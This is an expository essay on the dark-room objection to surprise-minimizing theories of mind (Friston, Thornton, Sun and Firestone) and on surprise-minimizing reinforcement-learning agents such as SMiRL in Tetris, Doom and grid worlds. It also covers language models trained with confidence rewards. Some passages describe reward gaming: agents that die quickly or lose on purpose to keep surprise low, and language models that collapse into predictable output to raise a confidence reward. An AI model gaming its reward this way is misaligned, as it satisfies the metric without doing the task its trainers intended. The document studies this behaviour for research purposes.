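# Surprise-Minimizing Agents, the Dark-Room Objection and the Collapse of Language Models Trained on Confidence

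## What is surprise, and what is the dark-room objection?

The dark-room objection is an argument against theories in which an agent, such as an animal or a machine, acts only to minimize surprise. According to the objection, such an agent should find the most predictable place it can reach, such as a dark, silent room, and stay there. Animals do not live like that. The objection arose in discussions of the free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that perception, learning and action all serve to keep surprise low.

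The argument may also apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since 2025, researchers have trained these models with rewards for confident output or for correct predictions, and many of them improve for a while and then collapse into repetitive, very short or unsuccessful behavior. The collapsed models look like agents that have walked into a dark room. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what "surprise" means in each case and whose probabilities are used to calculate it.

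### Surprise, entropy and free energy

In information theory surprise is a number. If an agent's model gives probability P(o) to an observation o, and o then occurs, the surprise is

surprise(o) = −log₂ P(o)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An observation to which the model gave probability 1 carries 0 bits, a fair coin toss carries 1, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which changes only the unit. Surprise in this sense can differ from the feeling of surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) repeats an example from the philosopher Andy Clark in which an elephant appears on stage during a magic show. The elephant has low surprise under a model that takes the setting into account, because odd things are common at magic shows, but the audience still gasps.

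Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(o) log₂ P(o)

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It measures how unpredictable a source remains to someone who knows its probabilities exactly. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

An event's surprise is always relative to the model that assigned it a probability. *Novelty or Surprise?* makes this point about *surprisal*, Tribus's word for the quantity, which assumes some context or model even when the formula shows no condition. The same paper mentions the *lexical surprisal* of computational linguistics, which is the negative log probability of a word given the words before it. Language models compute that quantity at every step.

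To say how far one distribution departs from another, information theorists use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ ( Q(x) / P(x) )

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise that comes from predicting with P when events follow Q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if P and Q are swapped. Suppose four sounds occur equally often, and a listener's model gives one of them probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The listener's average surprise is about 2.19 bits. Two of those bits are the entropy of the sounds, which no model could remove, and the remaining 0.19 is the KL divergence.

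Most of what matters to an agent lies behind its observations. It hears a tapping at the window and has to work out what is making it. A *generative model* is the agent's probabilistic account of how such observations come about:

P(x, o) = P(x) × P(o given x)

The joint probability P(x, o) is the probability of a hidden cause x multiplied by the probability that x would produce the observation o. To find the surprise of the tapping, the agent needs P(o), which is the sum of P(x, o) over every cause that could have produced the sound. A realistic model has far too many possible causes for the agent to compute this sum.

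Free energy gets around the sum. The agent holds a provisional distribution Q(x) over the causes, its current best guess, and compares that guess with its generative model. In the form that *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* gives, with slightly simpler notation,

F = KL( Q(x) ‖ P(x, o) ) = KL( Q(x) ‖ P(x given o) ) − log P(o)

The agent can compute the middle expression from things it already has. In the expression on the right, the last term is the surprise, and the KL divergence in front of it can never be negative. Free energy is therefore a computable upper bound on surprise. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, Friston (2010) calls this the theory's fundamental advance, because an agent cannot quantify its surprise directly but can quantify its free energy.

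Suppose rain and a loose branch are equally likely beforehand, and rain produces a tapping three times in four and the branch one time in four. Then P(tapping) is 1/2 and the surprise is 1 bit. An agent that stays undecided between rain and branch has a free energy of 1.21 bits. If it moves to the correct conclusion, a probability of 3/4 for rain, its free energy falls to 1 bit, the lowest it can reach with this model by thinking about the tapping. To lower it further, the agent has to make a different observation, for instance by moving to a quieter room.

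Older theories of perception already held that the brain reduces free energy through inference. Friston added that action reduces it too, and the dark-room objection concerns this claim about action.

### The objection as stated in 2012

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the dispute as a conversation, with Chris Thornton speaking as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher. Clark opens by asking why organisms play and explore if they succeed by staying out of states they did not anticipate. Friston summarizes his principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer" and sees no need for any other. This makes the objection harder to answer, because a theory with a separate drive for food or novelty could use that drive to explain why an agent leaves the dark room, while Friston's has to explain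 it through surprise alone.

For example, an agent might live in either of two rooms. In one, every observation is "dark", and in the other, each observation is one of four equally likely sounds, independent of the last. The agent keeps a separate count of each observation for each room and predicts observations in proportion to those counts. Every count starts at one, so the agent treats all five possible observations as equally likely at first. If the four sounds have come up equally often so far, the surprise of the next observation in each room is as follows.

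| Observations so far in that room | Dark room | Room with sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 4 | 0.85 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 20 | 0.25 bits | 2.06 bits |
| 100 | 0.06 bits | 2.01 bits |

Both rooms are equally surprising at first. With experience, the agent's surprise approaches 0 bits per observation in the dark room and 2 bits in the room with sounds, which are the entropies of the two rooms. Even after the agent has learned all it can about the sounds, each one still produces 2 bits of surprise, so the agent settles in the dark room.

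Hunger does not obviously change the result. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) answer this reply with the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that someone lying in the dark could predict the growing pangs until death. Hunger that arrives as predicted adds little surprise. The critic asks why *minimizing surprise* should make an animal get up and eat, as a real one would.

The agent in the two rooms takes its probabilities from the frequencies in its own data. That is a choice, and Thornton questions it in the 2012 conversation. He imagines going to a football match and finding all the players running around the edge of the pitch. He might adapt by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting. But the event was surprising only under his original interpretation, that this was football, and the adaptation reduces surprise only relative to that interpretation. Surprise has to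 be defined relative to a suitable interpretation before reducing it can produce sensible behavior. If the theory then explains that interpretation as a product of surprise reduction, it is circular.

Thornton then presents a dilemma for the hypothesis. If the theorist may credit the agent with any interpretation, the dark room is no threat, because some set of expectations will always make the agent's actual behavior unsurprising. But this makes the hypothesis true by definition. If instead the agent has no substantive interpretation and works from raw sensory data, with probabilities equal to the frequencies of its past inputs, the hypothesis has content but absurdly implies that the agent should block its senses or go to the least stimulating place available and stay there.

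Thornton illustrates the trouble with free interpretation with four imaginary camera robots whose job is to film a football match. All four minimize surprise and receive the same image, which has a blob of pink pixels in the top right corner. They differ only in how they assign probabilities.

- MIN1 bases its probabilities on the way light falls on solid objects. Pink is possible there but unlikely, so the robot moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
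- MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself. An image made of blobs is the least surprising kind, and the robot does nothing.
- MIN3 expects every patch of the image to have texture. It wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 models the world much as people do. It recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

None of them films the match. MIN2 and MIN3 also show that a dark room doesn't have to be dark. MIN3 ends up with a bright checkered pattern in view, which is what its model predicts best. For the rest of the argument, a dark room is any place that the agent can reach, where its observations are almost perfectly predictable and where it achieves nothing else.

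The dilemma is a good one, but it overlooks a possibility between "any interpretation" and "no interpretation", which is that something the agent doesn't choose, such as evolution, has fixed one interpretation. Friston uses this possibility in his reply. He argues that surprise is relative to the model an animal has inherited and learned, and that for most animals this model makes a dark room surprising. Friston and colleagues distinguish H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, from H(s|m), the average surprise of the sensations given a model m, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts the distinction in the same terms. Thornton objected that as long as nobody says how the model gets fixed, a vast range of situations will easily fit the principle.

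Later writers have found more than one problem in the dark-room objection. Sims separates a negative problem, that minimizing surprise seems to mean minimizing stimulation, from a positive one, that it seems too limited a motive to produce play and exploration. He adds a problem of triviality, which arises when a defender answers the positive problem by appealing to deep expectations that evolution has selected. Answering one problem can leave the others unanswered, since an agent might have a good reason to leave the dark room and still have no reason to do anything interesting outside it.

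### Earlier traces

The worry predates the name "dark-room objection". *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, a 2009 exposition of the free-energy approach, concedes that sampling the world to match one's expectations "may seem to preclude exploration". It briefly answers that the agent could search at random for inputs with low free energy, much as the eyes dart about a scene. This explains why the agent moves during the search, but not why it should keep moving once the search has succeeded.

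In February 2010 Thornton published *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, a short comment on an earlier review by Friston. The comment doesn't mention a dark room, but it raises the same problem of circularity. In Friston's account, the brain infers the causes of its sensations from within some range of possible causes, and Thornton could find no principle that settles what the range should be. He objected that agents can form an internal structure that matches the environment if and only if they already have one. Friston replied the same month that the form of the generative model and its priors (the probabilities it starts with) settle the range, and that natural selection can be seen as optimizing that form over evolutionary time. He gave a similar answer two years later.

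Fiorillo (2010) published the behavioral half of the objection that August in *A neurocentric approach to Bayesian inference*, a letter responding to another of Friston's reviews. He pointed out that animals tend to explore the least predictable inputs and avoid the predictable ones. Gaze, he noted, goes to the moving and uncertain parts of a scene rather than the static ones. Fiorillo also objected that the probability in Friston's "surprise" looked like a long-run frequency over imaginary states, rather than a probability conditional on information the brain has. This objection anticipates Thornton's question about where the probabilities come from.

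It is unclear who first described the problem in terms of a dark room. Friston and colleagues attribute the puzzle to unnamed "critics", and Thornton refers in their dialogue to the "so-called" dark-room problem, so the phrase was probably already in use when they submitted their 2012 paper in November 2011. Later discussions, including those by Sims and by Sun and Firestone, cite that paper for it. People still raise the simple version of the objection despite the replies to it. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making the same argument in a recent book, and rejects it on the same ground as Friston, that surprise is always relative to a model.

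### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the next token is an action and the rule that gives its probability is the *policy*, usually written π. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's surprise, under the model that generated it, is the sum of its tokens' lexical surprisals.

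Developers first train a language model on a very large body of existing text. This training literally minimizes surprise, because each adjustment makes the next token of the text a little more probable. The dark-room problem does not arise at this stage, since the model has no influence over what text comes next. Reinforcement learning removes that protection because the model now trains on text it has produced itself.

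In each round of this fine-tuning, the trainer supplies a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem, and the model samples several answers. A scoring rule assigns each answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of better-scoring answers become more probable and those of worse-scoring answers less probable. This repeats for thousands of rounds, each using answers from the newly updated model.

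A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It judges each answer against the others in its group. If the G answers to one prompt earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of an answer and a negative one lowers it. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A difference of 0.01 in reward can therefore change the answers' probabilities as much as the difference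 between right and wrong. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Trainers usually want the model to improve at a task without losing its general command of language. GRPO limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in a single update, and in its original form it also subtracts a penalty from the quantity it maximizes:

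penalty = β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and β is a number the trainer sets. The penalty grows as the trained model puts more probability on text to which the reference model gives low probability. If the reference model is evenly split between two answers and the trained model puts 90 percent on one of them, the KL divergence is about 0.53 bits, and it rises to 1 bit if the trained model puts all its probability on that answer.

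This procedure works the same way wherever the reward comes from. The reward may be a *verifiable reward*, which comes from a check outside the model, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. It may also be a *confidence reward*, which the trainer computes from the model's own output probabilities. One simple confidence reward is the average log probability of the tokens in an answer, which is the negative of the answer's average surprise per token.

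A language model trained with a reward for confidence is an agent that minimizes surprise over text it produces itself. It can raise its reward by settling on correct answers or by making its output so predictable that hardly any surprise remains, and the reward alone does not distinguish between the two.

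## Do agents built to minimize surprise stop acting?

Engineers can test one half of Thornton's dilemma, the prediction that a surprise-minimizing agent should retreat from stimulation if it takes its probabilities only from its own past observations. Since 2019 several groups have built agents very close to this description. Some stood still, as Thornton would expect, but others learned to play Tetris and dodge fireballs.

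### How SMiRL works

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", introduced the agent that most later experiments build on. The agent receives no score from the game it plays.

1. The agent observes the starting state and begins a list with it.
2. It fits a probability model p to all the states on the list.
3. It chooses an action on the basis of the current state, the parameters of p and the time step.
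4. It observes the next state s and receives the reward log p(s).
5. It adds s to the list and goes back to step 2.

Each episode begins with a new list. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy between episodes.

The reward is the negative of the new state's surprise under a model the agent has just built from its own experience. The average surprise cannot fall below the entropy of the states the agent visits, so the agent has to make those states repetitive to earn a high reward.

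The models can be very simple. Berseth and colleagues used a Tetris board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces of three squares. Their model records the share of earlier states in which each cell was full, and treats the cells as independent. If a cell was full in one of ten earlier states, finding it empty carries 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it full carries 3.32 bits. Three squares resting on such cells add about 9.5 bits at each step, until the agent clears them or they stay long enough for the model to assign them a higher probability.

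Step 3 lets the agent plan for changes in its own model. The reward for a given state changes during an episode as the list grows, and an agent that saw only the game couldn't tell why. An agent that also sees the model's parameters can learn how its actions now will affect what counts as familiar later. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, distinguishes going to states that are already familiar from acting so that future states become familiar, and credits the second strategy with the more complex behavior. In his example, building a house brings a series of novel states, but the finished house keeps out the weather for a long time.

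### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly after 2,000 rounds of training. It stopped losing games and did as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. The estimated entropy of its states was 5.2, compared with 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for an agent trained with random network distillation (RND), a common method of rewarding novelty. The RND agent kept making new patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its scores got worse as training went on.

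The Doom experiment used a scenario in which enemies appear over time and throw fireballs, and the player can only move left or right. The agent learned to dodge almost as well as one trained to avoid damage. Its entropy fell to −13.2, from −5.9 for random play. (Entropy can be negative here because the model treats pixel brightness as a continuous quantity.)

Berseth and colleagues also put a simulated two-legged robot in danger of falling. At the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 meter per second, it learned to brace itself against the ground. On a treadmill that carried it backwards at the same speed, it learned to jump forward. It also learned to keep its balance on a narrow pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. Rewarding low surprise reduced the share of episodes that ended in a fall in all three settings. On the treadmill, the hardest of the three, the robot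 learned a better walking gait when the researchers added a reward for novelty.

In another game, enemies chase the agent through a house. A room on the far side is safe, but the doors leading to it are in different places each time. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in exchange for much less later. This partly answers the objection that surprise-minimizing agents cannot explore, although the agent was looking for a quiet room where nothing would disturb it.

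### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues chose all these environments because they keep changing even if the agent does nothing. Blocks keep falling, fireballs keep coming and the treadmill keeps moving. In an *unstable* environment like these, outside forces keep producing new states, so the agent has to act to keep its observations predictable. Berseth and colleagues accept that inaction would be enough to minimize surprise in a *stable* environment, where little changes except through the agent's own actions. But they argue that the real world is full of disruption and that standard test environments are unrealistically static.

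The same reward had much less effect in several Atari games where novelty-seeking agents do well. In Space Invaders the SMiRL agent lowered the entropy only from 206.5 to 196.3, and in River Raid its entropy was slightly higher than that of random play. In Assault it lowered the entropy much more, from 181.8 to 124.9, and shot enemy ships well, but did so while hiding at the left of the screen.

An appendix to the paper describes behavior that looks more like the dark room. In Doom, early versions of the agent learned to die as fast as possible, because each death returned them to a similar starting state. The researchers had to switch on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, the agent quickly piled its pieces into a single tower and lost, which also kept entropy low. The researchers changed the game so that losing emptied the board without ending the episode or resetting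 the list of past states. After that, the agent learned to clear rows.

These changes affect how much the successes prove. Even in an unstable environment, the agent found a way to make its experience predictable that had nothing to do with playing well. It learned useful control only after the designers removed that option.

### Butterflies and Maze

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, including Berseth, built two simple grid worlds to separate the cases. Each has a small version of 10 by 10 cells and a large one of 32 by 32.

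- In *Butterflies*, butterflies move at random whatever the agent does. The agent catches one by reaching it, which removes it from the grid.
- In *Maze*, nothing moves except the agent. Somewhere in the maze is a goal.

The researchers counted butterflies caught and goals reached, but the surprise-driven agents received no reward for either. One agent, which had the SMiRL reward, caught butterflies but stood still in Maze. Another had the same reward with the sign reversed, so it sought surprise. It reached the goal in Maze but avoided the butterflies in Butterflies, since catching them would have made the world more predictable.

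The surprise minimizer's behavior follows from its reward, which is the logarithm of the probability its model gives the current state and so can't be higher than zero. If the agent in Maze never moves, every state is identical to the last, the model comes to give that state a probability of 1, and the reward is zero. No other policy can do better. In Butterflies, an agent that stands still faces more surprise than one that catches butterflies. Suppose six butterflies wander evenly over 100 cells, so that each cell contains one about 6 percent of the time. They then produce an average of about 33 bits of surprise per step. Five butterflies produce about 29 bits, so an early catch reduces surprise by roughly 4 bits at every later step once the model has adjusted.

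Hugessen and colleagues wanted one agent that could cope with both worlds. An earlier attempt, *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), had two policies take turns, one minimizing its own surprise and the other trying to put it in surprising situations. Hugessen and colleagues instead let a *bandit algorithm* choose the direction. Such an algorithm repeatedly picks from a few options, favoring those that have paid off well while still trying the others now and then. Before each episode it decided whether the agent would minimize or maximize surprise, and after the episode it received this feedback:

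feedback = | H(agent) − H(random) | / H(random)

H(agent) is the entropy of the states in that episode, and H(random) is the entropy that an agent acting at random produces in the same world. If random behavior gives 30 bits, a minimizing episode that ends at 12 bits scores 0.6 and a maximizing episode that ends at 33 bits scores 0.1, so the algorithm mostly chooses to minimize. The idea is that a random agent has no control over its surroundings, so a large difference in either direction is a sign of control.

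The adaptive agent settled on maximizing surprise in Maze, where it reached the goal, and on minimizing it in Tetris and the large Butterflies world, where it caught more than half of the butterflies. In the small Butterflies world, it maximized surprise and avoided the butterflies. Even a random agent catches most of them in such a small space, so avoiding them changed the entropy about as much as catching them did. When the researchers varied the number of butterflies in the large world, the agent avoided them when they were very dense and caught nearly all of them when they were very sparse. The feedback measures how much the agent influences entropy, but whether that influence is useful depends on the world. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, entropy had little connection to the score, because an agent trained on the score produced about as much entropy as a random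 one.

### Later tests

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) rebuilt the small versions of both worlds to test PRIME, their own method based on information gain. They trained each type of agent 15 times, with six butterflies in the grid. Their comparison included RND and "disagreement", a curiosity reward for states that several learned models predict differently.

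| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the Maze goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

The Maze rates are averages over each run's best 20 consecutive episodes. SMiRL again failed almost completely in Maze, where 12 of the 15 runs never reached the goal in any episode counted in this average. Its success in Butterflies looks weaker than before. An agent that goes to the center of the grid and stays there, ignoring the butterflies, catches 2.45 per episode, only slightly fewer than SMiRL's 2.71. This comparison slightly understates SMiRL's performance, because its average includes the early episodes in which it was still learning. In its best stretches it averaged 3.94. It also trained for 250,000 steps, while Hugessen and colleagues trained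 their agents for 10 million.

The result for RND is a more serious revision. Hugessen and colleagues had used their surprise-maximizing agent to represent curiosity methods in general, and it failed in Butterflies. But RND, which seeks novelty, did well in both worlds. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that a caught butterfly never comes back, so the random movement runs out during the episode and cannot hold a curious agent's attention forever, unlike the noise in the noisy-television problem. Butterflies therefore shows that minimizing surprise can lead to useful action, but not that seeking novelty must fail there. In Maze, every agent without a task reward, including the curious ones, no longer reached the goal reliably late in training.

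*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with simulated ones in an arena where a robot "predator" chases the animal and hits it with puffs of air. The mice waited near the entrance and kept to the walls, while the simulated agent ran straight for its reward. The researchers added a version of the SMiRL reward, which penalizes surprise, hoping to make the agent more cautious, but its paths hardly changed. This is a weak test of the dark-room prediction, because the agent still had a reward for reaching the goal. The researchers also measured surprise differently, as the error in predicting the next state from a learned model of the world. By that measure, running across the arena is unsurprising if the agent can predict its own run, whereas in SMiRL any unfamiliar position is surprising.

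Agents rewarded for a related goal, control rather than low surprise, can also get stuck. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tested agents that seek *empowerment*, which is a strong and reliable influence over what happens next. In deterministic environments, these agents settled into a "comfort zone" near their starting point or far from walls and lava.

An agent that only minimizes surprise stops acting when doing nothing makes its observations at least as predictable as any action would. This can happen even in surroundings that keep changing. Hugessen and colleagues also ran their agents on the Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road with constant traffic, and the surprise minimizer scored zero. A likely reason is that the chicken can't affect the traffic, so crossing the road only adds to the variety of what the agent sees. In Tetris and Butterflies,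 by contrast, the agent can remove the source of the disruption, and on the cliff it can prevent the fall.

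## Do prior expectations answer the objection?

Friston answers that the dark-room objection relies on the wrong quantity. Unlike the agents in Tetris and Maze, an animal starts with an inherited model, which may give a dark room a very low probability.

A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations, but the agent minimizes H(s|m), their average surprise under its model. The two differ by a KL divergence:

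H(s|m) = H(s) + KL( actual sensations ‖ the model's predictions )

A dark room brings the first term to zero but can make the second large. Friston and colleagues compare it to arriving for a football match and finding the ground empty. There is little to see, but anyone who expected a match will be surprised. They add that some animals do live in dark rooms. Troglophiles have evolved to find their way around caves and are not surprised by them.

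### The two rooms again

In the earlier example, an agent that learned all its probabilities from experience settled in the dark room. Suppose the agent instead has a fixed model that gives "dark" a probability of 1/16 and each of the four sounds 15/64.

| | Dark room | Room with sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the observations | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| KL divergence from the model | 4 bits | 0.09 bits |
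| Average surprise under the model | 4 bits | 2.09 bits |

The agent now leaves the dark room. A weaker expectation would also work, as long as the model gives every sound the same probability and "dark" a probability below 1/5. Minimizing surprise therefore doesn't lead every agent to the dark, and the objection fails as a general proof.

But the same model leads to another kind of dark room. Suppose that in a third room, one of the four sounds repeats forever. The average surprise there is also 2.09 bits per observation, so the agent has no reason to prefer variety. If that sound's probability in the model is slightly higher, at 16/64, and one of the others is reduced to compensate, the average surprise is 2 bits in the monotonous room and still 2.09 in the varied one. Average surprise under a fixed model is lowest wherever the single most expected observation occurs every time. One of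 Thornton's camera robots settled in such a place, in front of a tartan flag.

Friston also answers this, by arguing that the world keeps changing, so agents that survive in it must expect to move through a succession of states. An agent that expects each sound to give way to another will leave the monotonous room. This works, but only because the agent now expects variety as well as sound.

### Are these expectations really desires?

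Sun and Firestone think that such additions can go on forever. They are criticizing *predictive processing*, the family of theories in which the brain minimizes *prediction error*, the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, then perhaps they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute about behaviorism. The linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and airplanes although nobody rewards them for it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained such behavior as "self-reinforcement". Chomsky replied that this explanation was either false or so flexible that it could account for anything, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations based on self-prediction.

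A short calculation supports them. Take any list of rewards r(o) for observations and define a model by

P(o) = 2^r(o) / Σ 2^r(o′)

where the sum runs over all possible observations. The surprise of each observation is then a constant minus its reward, so the agent with the lowest average surprise is also the agent with the highest average reward. The fixed model in the two-room example is what results from a reward of 0 for darkness and about 1.91 for each sound. As Thornton warned, some model will make any choice unsurprising. For a model to explain the choice, there has to be evidence for it other than the choice itself.

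Friston accepts part of the charge, calling it a deliberate tautology that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist" and comparing it to the tautology that fit organisms survive. Sims finds the comparison reassuring, since almost nobody denies that natural selection is an empirical theory. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, objects that existing is not the same as being well adapted. A change in the environment can make an organism sterile without killing it, and evolution depends on reproduction, which the free-energy principle does little to explain.

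Friston explains an animal's expectations by arguing that evolution favors the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. An agent that lives in the dark and expects only darkness has an average surprise of zero. An agent that lives among the four sounds and predicts them as well as possible still averages 2 bits. If selection favored only low surprise, the first agent would win, and the dark-room problem would reappear at the level of species. Animals that expect noise and light exist because food and mates are found where there is noise and light. This is a good explanation, but it relies on survival and reproduction rather than low surprise.

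Two replies to Sun and Firestone appeared in 2020. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that the brain's predictions have an optimistic bias. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, and the resulting error drives it to look for food. They consider this testable because, once a scientist has specified an organism, its niche and the states it needs to stay alive, everything else it does should follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. They answer the charge of circularity by saying that explanations based on desire have the same problem, since explaining a charitable act by a desire to be charitable isn't very informative.

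The proposal is most convincing for bodily needs. Without watching an animal choose between rooms, a physiologist can find out which glucose levels it survives, so there is independent evidence for the expectation. But in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body requires. The room meets every bodily expectation, and people would still want to leave. Like the room with the repeating sound, it provides the most expected observations all the time. A theorist could add expectations about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone ask what makes these the optimistic ones. An ascetic's optimistic prediction may be a day of solitary meditation rather than a feast. They conclude that an "optimistic" prediction is just one that matches what the person wants.

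They also describe predictions that people try to falsify. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may carry less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If predictions are self-fulfilling, this expectation should lead to more drinking.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy had already addressed a similar case in the comments on his blog post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*. A reader described wanting a date with someone while fully expecting a refusal. Hohwy suggested that a confident long-term expectation of finding a partner drives the attempt, and that the expected refusal reflects uncertainty about how to find one. The drinker could likewise have a deep expectation of staying healthy. The reader worried that one could accommodate any behavior by picking the right level of expectation. Hohwy agreed that this is a risk and said that theorists should support any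 expectation they propose with experiments or with evidence of similar expectations in other settings.

The other 2020 reply, *Curious Inferences* by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, relies mainly on the value of information. They answer the charge of triviality by describing the free-energy principle as a framework that generates testable hypotheses and is not itself one. They concede that it may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters. Sun and Firestone respond that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework usefully explains, and that its supporters had promised it would explain all of them.

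*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) helps settle the question by separating two theories that both sides had conflated. In the optimistic version, a single set of predictions both describes the world and drives action. In the version that Friston and others introduced in 2015, the agent's beliefs about how the world works are separate from its distribution over preferred outcomes, and it favors actions that it believes will lead to those outcomes. If such an agent prefers to see red but explores an entirely blue world, it learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red.

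These preferred outcomes are *prior preferences*, fixed expectations that work as goals. Junker and colleagues argue that they function exactly as desires do, because they guide action and do not change when beliefs do. In their view, a theorist can claim that the mind contains only predictions or claim to explain all of behavior, but not both. This seems right, and it means that prior preferences can explain why the agent leaves the dark room, but Friston can then no longer claim to need no principle besides avoiding surprise.

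### Hunger and the long run

Hohwy offers another reply, which does not rely on expectations about rooms. He argues that the brain minimizes average prediction error over the long run. A stay in the dark keeps error low for a while, but hunger, thirst and loneliness then raise it, as do eventual visits from relatives and the landlord.

One reader objected that people do expect hunger, several times a day. Hohwy answered that they expect it only at certain times. If someone has learned that hunger arrives about every eight hours and goes away with a meal, hunger that never stops is a prediction error.

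To see what this assumes, suppose the original agent, which has learned both rooms perfectly, can also get hungry. It expects to be hungry in one observation out of eight, whatever it hears. In the noisy room it can eat, so hunger comes at the expected rate and adds an average of 0.54 bits of surprise to the 2 bits from the sounds, for a total of 2.54. In the dark room it is soon hungry all the time, and each observation carries 3 bits of surprise, so the agent leaves. If it instead expects to be hungry a quarter of the time, the surprise is 2 bits in the dark room and 2.81 in the noisy one, so the agent stays and starves. The result depends on how unexpected hunger is compared with how unpredictable the world outside is, not on the agent's need for food.

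The agent must also keep its expectation while it starves. If it learns about hunger as it learned about the rooms, constant hunger soon becomes as predictable as darkness, which was Klein's point about the growing pangs. Hohwy told the same reader that priors come from experience and compared them to a running average. But with such an average, a starving animal would become increasingly certain of hunger. The long-run reply therefore works only if some expectations about the body resist experience, which makes it a version of Friston's reply.

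It also leaves the length of the long run unspecified. Sun and Firestone ask whether the relevant period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They mention a terminally ill patient who takes an exciting trip, with little time left to benefit from better predictions. A long horizon doesn't automatically rule out starvation either, because a dead animal makes no more observations and so adds no more surprise. In *Predictive Processing*, a short note on the debate, Klein (2020) points to the opposite problem, that a long-run answer is no use when a lion is approaching.

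### Can the agent unlearn its expectations?

When an expectation fails, the agent can change either the world or the expectation. A thirsty person who expects to drink can find water or stop expecting to drink. Sun and Firestone observe that changing the expectation may well be easier, and ask why anyone who only minimizes error would bother to find water.

The two-room example gives an idea of how long an expectation would last. Suppose the agent again learns from separate counts for each room, but the counts in both rooms start at 4 for darkness and 15 for each sound. Its first observation in the dark room carries 4 bits of surprise, as it did under the fixed model. After 15 dark observations, the next one carries 2.06 bits, which is less than the 2.09 bits the agent expects in the noisy room. After 100, the next one carries 0.66 bits.

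Larger starting counts only delay this. The dark room becomes the less surprising room once the agent has stayed there about 0.22 times as long as the experience the starting counts represent. With counts a million times larger, that is about 14.4 million observations, or 166 days at one per second. An agent that can move freely will leave long before then, but one that has been locked in for long enough will stay when the door opens.

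Predictive-processing theorists call the weight of an expectation its *precision*. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. They treat the difference between a goal and a belief as a matter of degree. If a child sees herself as brilliant at mathematics and then finds that she isn't, she revises the expectation, and what had been a goal becomes an ordinary belief. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the signals from the stomach. In their account, the agent's model also includes an expectation about when to act and when to revise.

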